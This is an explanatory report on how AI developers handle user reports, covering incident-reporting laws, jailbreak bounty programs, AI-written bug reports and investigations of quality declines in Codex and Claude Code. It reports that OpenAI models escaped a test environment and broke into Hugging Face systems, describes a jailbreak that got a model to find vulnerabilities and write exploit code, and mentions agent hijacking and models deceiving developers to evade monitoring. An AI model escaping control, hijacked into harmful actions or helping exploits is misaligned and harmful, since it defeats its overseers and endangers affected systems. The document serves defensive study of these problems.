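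People can invent reports, sometimes because they want a feature removed. If staff turn off a feature in response to a false report and no one checks the report again, the feature could stay off permanently. Any temporary measure should therefore have an owner and a date by which staff decide whether to keep it.

### When a report may start a legal clock

Some laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities by a deadline, and a developer may first learn of an incident from a user's message. The main American laws are *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's law covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

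The two laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any one of these:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
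- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behavior that an evaluation was designed to provoke doesn't count.

Very few user reports will describe anything like this. Grok's invented review queues, for example, deceived a user, but not to escape xAI's monitoring. Even the most prominent AI incident of 2026 seems to have fallen outside the definition. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake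 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), so developers should check for amendments.

The European Union's rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that some of these terms are vague.

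The Act itself doesn't set a deadline in days for these providers, but the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice does. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
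| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Reports from the public | The state accepts them | The state accepts them | Companies tell users where to report |

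If a user writes that the assistant gave their father the wrong dose and that he died, the California and New York laws would probably not require a report. One death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe, and a wrong answer is probably not "loss of control", though neither law defines that term. A company that signed the EU Code might have ten days to report the death. The Code covers deaths that the company "suspect[s] with reasonable likelihood" its model led to, so the company can't safely wait until engineers have reproduced the failure.

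It is less clear when such a suspicion counts as awareness of the model's involvement. The American laws are similarly unclear, because they refer to what the developer discovers or learns without specifying whose knowledge counts. If a support agent reads the message on Monday and a lawyer sees it the following Monday, New York's 72 hours may already have passed. The cautious approach is to count from when any employee first read a credible report. The system should record that time automatically, and anyone who decides that an incident isn't reportable should write down why.

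Companies that sign the Code also agree to look for incidents in social media posts, among other sources, which makes public complaints harder to ignore. Their first report can leave out what they don't yet know. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses. They must keep the records for at least five years. One report can cover several similar incidents that occur close together, but the first incident's deadline still applies. A combined report is much easier to write if the team has grouped its user reports well.

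Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, although act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In New York, a large developer that fails to file can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Anyone can also confidentially report a critical safety incident directly to California through an online portal. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests in both California and New York. California will publish yearly anonymized summaries, with the first due on January 1, 2027, and New York will start a year later. The summaries may show how many incidents the authorities have reviewed, but they won't help a developer recognize a failure that another company has already seen.

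OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this disclosure but may not cover future incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterward. A developer can answer such questions much more easily if it keeps a dated history of each serious report.

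Article 73 of the Act separately covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, ten if the system may have caused a death, and two for widespread violations or disruption of critical infrastructure. Hunton gave August 2026 as the starting date, but Uuk reports that a related duty for these systems now applies only from December 2, 2027. A company that builds such a system on someone else's model should confirm the current starting date and agree with the model's developer on how quickly each will pass serious reports to the other.

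## Handling jailbreak reports and running bounty programs

Most user reports come from people who ran into a failure while trying to get a good answer. Someone who reports a jailbreak was trying to cause the failure and may have spent days doing it, so the report shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

Ordinary complaints rarely reveal jailbreaks, because a person who uses one to cause harm gets the answer they wanted and has no reason to press thumbs-down. Developers have to search their logs, test the model themselves, or hear from outsiders who look for jailbreaks. One way to encourage outsiders to report what they find is a bug bounty, which pays for reports of qualifying flaws.

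How often a jailbreak works matters less than what an attacker gains from the answer and how much skill it takes to get it. Even if a jailbreak works on only one attempt in 20, someone who tries it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Judging a single jailbreak report

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models partly because of a jailbreak report. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was offered to selected organizations. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way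 to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak was real, but it apparently gave attackers no new ability. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. The government lifted its controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a new safeguard, so the decision doesn't show which side was right about the original risk.

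Anthropic also checked a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. It found that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so someone reporting a jailbreak in good faith could easily name the wrong model.

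Anthropic has since published a draft of the severity scale it is developing with other companies. It covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity and scores each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
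- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which staff can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

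Adding up the scores can give a moderate total to a jailbreak that is very powerful but narrow, difficult and secret, so the option to raise the level is important. The discoverability score can also change suddenly if the reporter publishes the technique, so staff should review the scores whenever something changes.

The severity of a jailbreak matters because blocking it can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's new safeguard stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic didn't say how many more. For example, a safeguard that blocked 990 of 1,000 weekly jailbreak attempts and 0.1% of 10 million weekly harmless requests would interrupt 10,000 harmless requests a week, about ten for every jailbreak attempt it stopped. That may be well worth it if the jailbreak helps people attack hospitals,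 but it makes little sense if any free model gives the same answer.

### What the current programs accept

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run public bounty programs, and all three exclude most jailbreaks.

In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) offers rewards for reports of risks that may not count as ordinary security flaws. One is agent hijacking, in which an attacker's text makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak private information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time, so one that hijacks 5% of the agents that read a web page doesn't qualify, even if it affects hundreds of users.

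OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program but periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers must apply to join these campaigns. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Google created a separate bounty program for AI in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in major products such as Search and the Gemini app. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a payment to $30,000. Google wants people to keep reporting jailbreaks and alignment issues, but through the feedback buttons in its products instead. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025),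 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that these buttons record the user's context and the model version, which staff need to diagnose the behavior and change how the whole model is trained. A bounty program judges each report separately, so it is a poor way to find the patterns across many reports that such training should be based on.

Anthropic's public bounty, under rules dated May 2026, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. But Anthropic has run invite-only programs for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers. One in August 2024 offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and another in 2025 raised the maximum to $25,000. Both tested safeguards that the company hadn't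 yet released. In mid-2026, Anthropic also opened a channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, though it didn't mention a reward in the announcement.

A fourth program, Mozilla's 0DIN, does pay for jailbreaks. It covers models from several developers and offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards.

| Program | Jailbreaks | What else it covers |
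|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Private campaigns only | Agent hijacking, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account restrictions |
| Google's AI program | Feedback buttons, no reward | Attacks that change or leak a victim's data, theft of a model |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Email, or HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Flaws in infrastructure and code |
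| 0DIN | $500 to $1,000 | Model theft, tampering with a model's data, escapes from the isolated space where it runs code |

Finding no jailbreaks is limited evidence that none exist. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. If they spent 3,000 hours, the result is still compatible with a rate of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Once the model was public, people could easily spend 100,000 hours trying. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

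### Whether to pay for jailbreaks

The main argument for excluding jailbreaks is that developers can't fix them the way they fix ordinary bugs. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can be fairly sure the bug is gone, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may find that a variant still works. Blocking the variants one by one may also make the model less useful to other users. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A program that paid for every jailbreak might therefore keep paying indefinitely while the model became only slightly safer.

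The main argument against relying on a feedback button for jailbreak reports is that developers lose useful ones. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, or tell only one of the affected developers. Someone who has spent two weeks on a dangerous jailbreak has little reason to submit it alongside complaints about formatting, especially when they may never get a reply. They might post it publicly instead, which would bring them attention but also give attackers the technique.

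OpenAI judges other flaws by whether they have a discrete fix, which also favors easily repaired flaws over harmful ones. A report that an assistant gives wrong doses may earn nothing if the only remedy is months of retraining, while a minor leak that a programmer can close in an afternoon may qualify.

Old jailbreaks are still useful because a developer can try them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short. That count doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks, since all 11 could be narrow. The counts depend on which jailbreaks 0DIN had collected and don't measure their severity, but they suggest that the newer models were harder to jailbreak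 with known methods.

Jailbreak reports are worth having, even though it seems reasonable to refuse payment for most of them. A developer could accept all reports through a proper form, reply to each, and pay only for jailbreaks that are severe or work in a new way. The private campaigns come close to this for a few kinds of harm, but they miss people outside the campaign who find something dangerous.

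### How rewards affect what people report

A reward program adds selection bias because researchers look for the problems that pay best. Suppose a jailbreak worth $1,000 takes 20 hours to find and document, and there is a 60% chance that the developer already knows about it and will pay nothing. The expected payment is $400, or $20 an hour. Spending the same 20 hours on an attack worth $20,000 would bring in an expected $50 an hour, even with only a 5% chance of success. If most reports concern stolen data, that may be only because those reports pay best.

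Developers generally don't pay for reports of flaws they already know about. Google (2023) excluded known issues from its rewards for AI flaws, and Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, provided that it can fully reproduce the report. This saves money, but researchers who expect no payment may not send duplicate reports, which help show how easy a flaw is to find. If five researchers independently find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too, and the developer should raise the jailbreak's discoverability score.

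Payment rules can also encourage researchers to withhold findings. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Suppose a researcher has two variants of a flaw worth $5,000. Reporting both together earns $5,000. If they report one and wait for the fix, there may be a 40% chance that the other still works and that staff accept it as a new flaw, so waiting is worth another $2,000 on average. The researcher risks losing that money if someone else reports the second variant first, and users remain exposed to it in the meantime. It is hard to know how common this is because researchers keep the withheld variants secret.

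Rewarding reports of broad flaws gives researchers less reason to hold back variants. Anthropic's 2024 program did this by accepting only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). A developer could also pay a bonus for each variant in the original report and ask the researcher to try to break the fix.

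A first-come rule also encourages people to send a report before they understand the flaw. Google's bonus for quality and Anthropic's requirement that reports be reproducible discourage this. Rewards also give researchers a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, so staff should rate each finding themselves. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, told an audience that the hope of a reward is "why every report is labeled critical".

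### Machine-written reports

Language models have made it much easier to write a plausible bug report, whether or not there is a bug. In 2025 and early 2026, curl's bounty program received so many worthless reports that Stenberg tried several ways to discourage them. He added a question about AI use to the form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

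The worthless reports then almost disappeared, but the workload remained. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Nearly all the reporters had used AI, and 15% to 16% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems.

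Better AI tools, rather than the end of the bounty, are probably the main reason for this improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same trend, and it's unlikely that they had all stopped paying bounties at the same time.

Good reports can overwhelm a small team too, because someone has to read and check each one. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the maintainers felt relieved within days. No emergency came up during the month. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, and he expected many duplicate reports when reporting reopened.

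Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, in its bounty program for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already warned about reports of invented bugs in March, according to Keverenge (2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

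Google was still paying for reports when the invalid ones arrived, while curl had stopped paying. This fits the idea that money attracts bad reports, but the programs also covered different software and may have judged reports differently, so these two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of payment from other factors.

Jailbreak programs could have an even bigger problem with volume, since a model can write thousands of variants of one jailbreak in an hour. Their advantage is that software can replay submissions automatically. A developer could require the exact input and settings, replay each submission (many more times for the most dangerous subjects), and discard those that never work. It could then group the rest by which safeguard would block them. Experts would still have to judge whether an answer about, say, a pathogen is both correct and dangerous, but they would have far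 fewer reports to review.

This is probably more useful than asking whether a person or a model wrote the report. Anthropic already takes a similar approach in its public bounty, where it requires a working demonstration of each flaw and may close false or theoretical reports from AI tools.

### Legal protection and flaws that several developers share

Longpre and colleagues, who proposed the standard flaw report, also want developers to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness problems, which security bounties often don't cover.

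Researchers need legal protection because testing can break a developer's terms of service. Longpre and Appel note that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which could cover much ordinary safety research. They recommend a safe harbor, in which the developer promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the program's rules. They also want researchers to be able to report anonymously and talk to the developer while it works on a fix, which a simple email address doesn't allow.

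Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's program covers safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic now has a proper channel for reporting some jailbreaks. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty rules, but only if they acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Those rules exclude jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether the promise protects someone who tests for jailbreaks and emails the results. A developer that wants such reports should say explicitly that its promise covers the people who send them.

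There has been less progress on sharing reports between companies. The coordination center that Longpre and Appel propose would also inform companies that build products on an affected model, but today researchers mostly have to pass on reports themselves. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. In its bounty rules, Anthropic also asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to third parties until it confirms in writing that they can, though they remain free to report similar flaws elsewhere. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may find it hard to follow both rules, because a report to the second company can reveal how to attack the first company's model.

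The Fable 5 case shows what can happen without a shared process. Amazon's finding reached the government, but on the day of the suspension Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had to work out which report had prompted the order. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The draft severity scale would help companies and officials describe a jailbreak in the same terms, but they would still need a way to send each other reports.

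A coordination center would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so a leak from it could be worse than a leak from any one company. Longpre and Appel recognize that sharing a flaw before it is fixed can be dangerous, and suggest that the center keep sensitive reports confidential for a set period. This works for ordinary software because the period can end once most users have installed the fix. But a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so someone would have to decide when publishing it does more good than harm.

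Sharing every jailbreak with every developer could also create too much work, because each company would have to check its competitors' reports as well as its own. It makes sense to start by sharing only severe jailbreaks that someone has reproduced on at least two companies' models. Developers could then see whether sharing helps before they build a system for the rest.

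## Tracing a group of reports to its cause

By the time someone takes charge of a group of reports, the team usually knows what goes wrong and roughly how often, but it still has to find out which part of the system is responsible. OpenAI in October 2025 and Anthropic in the spring of 2026 both investigated the same vague complaint that a coding assistant had got worse, and reached quite different conclusions.

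### From a pattern to a cause

Suppose users have sent 400 reports that a coding assistant forgets what it was doing. An engineer can start by comparing the reported sessions with all sessions from the same weeks.

| | Share of reports | Share of all sessions | Relative chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version of the app | 70% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Resumed after a break of an hour or more | 60% | 12% | 11 |
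| Older servers | 22% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Windows | 31% | 33% | 0.9 |

The last column compares sessions that have the feature with sessions that don't. For resumed sessions, the value is (60 / 12) / (40 / 88) = 11.

This doesn't prove that the break causes the forgetting, because resumed sessions also tend to be long, and a long session contains more to forget. The engineer should repeat the comparison among long sessions only. If resumed sessions make up 30% of long sessions and 65% of the reports about long sessions, the figure falls to 4.3, so length explains only part of the pattern. It also helps to compare each reported session with unreported sessions by the same user, because some people report far more than others.

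Next, the engineer compares the dates of the reports with a log of changes. The log should cover the model, system prompt, harness, servers and any experiments, and give the date each change reached each group of users. A matching date is weak evidence when a product changes often. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of Claude Code on 13 of the first 18 days of April, so almost any jump in complaints during that period would have come within a day or two of a release.

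Next, before running any tests, the team should write down its rival explanations and what each one predicts. Otherwise, the team can easily make any result fit a favorite theory.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The app loses information after a break | Failures start after the first long break | Continue a copy of the session without the break |
| Older servers give worse answers | The same session fails more often on them | Send the session to both kinds of server |
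| A new system prompt does harm | Failures start when each user gets the prompt | Restore the old prompt |
| Users have taken on longer projects | Sessions of equal length fail as often as before | Rerun old sessions |

Each test changes only one factor, but when a failure has several causes, removing one won't make it disappear. If three faults each account for four percentage points of a 12% failure rate, fixing one lowers the rate to 8%, and the team would need about 880 tries each with and without the fix to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that expects the failure to vanish might reject a correct explanation. Two changes can also cause harm only in combination, so if no single removal helps, the team should try removing them in pairs.

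### OpenAI's search for ghosts in Codex

Public complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. According to Tibo, neither the company's own use of Codex nor its main metrics showed a problem. OpenAI still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time and announced a plan on October 24.

The day after the announcement, OpenAI released a new version of the feedback command. Users could now label a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add an explanation. Engineers could trace each report to the servers and hardware that had handled the request. OpenAI also encouraged people to use the command more, because it wanted enough reports to notice a problem on any one kind of hardware. If one kind of server handles 1% of requests and users send 100 reports a day, only about one of those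 reports will involve that kind of server, and a doubling in its rate of reports could easily go unnoticed for a week or two. With the new tools and more help from users, the team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as the public, which made them more likely to run into the public's bugs.

The engineers then simplified the system by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on for some users and off for others. They also began removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, so two people with the same version of Codex could be running different software.

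For a week, a small squad did nothing but think of possible causes and test them one by one.

| Suspect | What the engineers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Tested each kind and compared how many users stayed | Slightly worse results, so they removed it |
| Summaries of long conversations | Tested sessions with different numbers of summaries | Results got worse as summaries accumulated |
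| File edits | Read users' reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Slowness | Checked response times and reported sessions | No general slowdown, but the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits |
| Switches of language | Examined how the system picks tokens | A bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
| App versions, web search and prompt changes | Tested each | No decline |
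| The layer that passes requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the tokens it sent | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

To study the hardware, OpenAI trained statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour, based on factors that included the hardware, app version, operating system, time of day and subscription plan. People stop working for many reasons, so whether they keep using Codex is weak evidence of answer quality. It is more convincing here because direct tests of the older hardware supported the same conclusion. OpenAI didn't publish the size of either effect.

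The language bug was in a method that restricts which tokens the model can choose, so that its output fits a required format. A software mistake made the model continue from sequences of tokens unlike those it normally sees. In one example, an English explanation of some code switched to Korean partway through. Users can easily describe this failure, but it is rare, so it would have been hard to find without their reports.

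OpenAI changed Codex so that it no longer summarizes earlier summaries, and added a warning about long conversations. The company also planned quick measures to limit risky sequences of file edits, since a user could lose a file if something interrupted the model between deleting and recreating it. Training later models not to delete and recreate files would take longer.

The team found no single large cause that would explain a steady decline. It concluded that several smaller problems had combined with changes in how people used Codex, some of which its own new features had encouraged. For example, a growing share of sessions used summaries. Suppose Codex succeeds in 90% of sessions without a summary and 75% of sessions with one. If the share with summaries rises from 10% to 40%, overall success falls from 88.5% to 84%, even if the model and the app stay the same. Users were also connecting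 more outside tools to Codex, while simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests.

Many of the complaints were therefore probably right, though they didn't have a common cause. A week of searching can't rule out a cause that nobody on the squad thought of. OpenAI turned the project into a permanent team.

### Anthropic's three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. It traced them to three changes in the software around the model and published its findings on April 23. Programmers who used the API, which lets other companies' software send requests directly to the model, weren't affected.

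| | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | March 4 | March 26 | April 16 |
| Ended | April 7, but later for some users | April 10 | April 20 |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Effect | Claude seemed less intelligent | Forgetting, repetition and odd choices of tools | Worse code |
| Why it got through | Tests showed only a slight loss | It needed an idle session, and other changes hid it | The usual tests showed no loss |

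**Lower effort.** The effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. In February, Anthropic set the default to high for Opus 4.6, and some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly worse, so Anthropic made it the default and told users in a dialog. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually decided it had made the wrong tradeoff. It had seen the loss in its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

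Anthropic's account gives April 7 as the end of medium effort, but the changelog for that day lists the return to high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and people who pay through an API key or a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the same change for Pro and Max subscribers who use Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Many individual subscribers therefore probably stayed on medium effort for about two weeks longer. An analyst who relied on the April 7 date would have seen these subscribers' complaints continue and might have wrongly ruled out effort as a cause.

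**Lost reasoning.** Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic changed the software to drop old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the software dropped it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

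The bug also stopped the servers from reusing work they had saved from previous requests. Anthropic thinks this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. But on March 26, the day it introduced the bug, the company also announced that sessions during busy hours would use up those limits faster. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Anyone who noticed their limits running out faster already had an explanation, so the bug would have been easy to miss.

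The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. An unrelated server experiment inside the company also made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how the app displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code changes, along with the other code they needed for context, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

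Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to shorten its answers. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the instruction.

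A drop of this size is difficult to detect. If the success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a team needs about 2,900 attempts with the instruction and 2,900 without it for an 80% chance of finding a clear difference. With 300 of each, the chance is only about 15%. A team that runs many tests will also see some declines by chance, and Anthropic didn't say how many tests or attempts it ran. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also said that the instruction had hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the instruction by itself might not have revealed a problem.

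Outsiders would have had trouble tracing this fault from public records. The changelog lists more than 30 changes for April 16 but omits the new instruction.

### What users contributed, and why it took so long

Anthropic wrote that users who used the feedback command, or posted specific examples that others could reproduce, "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

An exchange on the forum Hacker News in early April shows how such reports can narrow the search for a cause. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, asked one user for the ID number of a report sent from a bad session. Another user supplied five, and Cherny read the transcripts. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting couldn't be the cause. Claude had invented details, such as a version number, on turns where it hadn't reasoned at all, while the turns with long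 reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested turning it off.

The user who had supplied the five IDs tried this and still got poor results, though someone else said it made a huge difference. Neither reported a controlled comparison. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning was still active then and may have caused some of the trouble. Anthropic doesn't mention adaptive thinking in its final account. Adaptive thinking may have been another cause, or Cherny may have noticed a real pattern that didn't explain most of the complaints.

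Many users were angry about how long the company took to explain the problem. In mid-April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to the maximum and still found that Claude Code was sloppy, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes. The company's advice to raise the effort setting was useless to such a user. After Anthropic published its findings, some users said they felt "gaslit" by its earlier responses, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, was glad that Anthropic was addressing the problem but said "a month to get this out is crummy". A software executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first fault.

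Anthropic explained that the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The faults also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. This is a good explanation for the bug, which Anthropic fixed after 15 days, but a weaker one for the effort setting, because the company knew what it had changed and users began complaining soon afterward.

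While it was investigating, Anthropic could also have told users that it had confirmed one cause, was looking for others, and particularly wanted reports from people already using high effort. That would have made its advice more accurate and brought in the most useful evidence.

Since then, Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce more gradually any changes that might make Claude less capable. Some causes may still be undiscovered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the company didn't address complaints that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect. It also describes a user who said the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed them. The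 wording this user quoted, such as "short and concise", doesn't match the instruction Anthropic withdrew, so it may have come from a different part of the prompt.

### The claim that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose

While Anthropic was investigating, many users concluded that the company had secretly weakened Claude to save computing power. They had some reason to suspect this. Anthropic had tightened its usage limits, suffered outages and gained customers very quickly, and it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. It also said it never intentionally degrades its models.

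The most detailed public evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) includes a version of the analysis that Claude wrote from the user's logs. The number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it more than six times as often.

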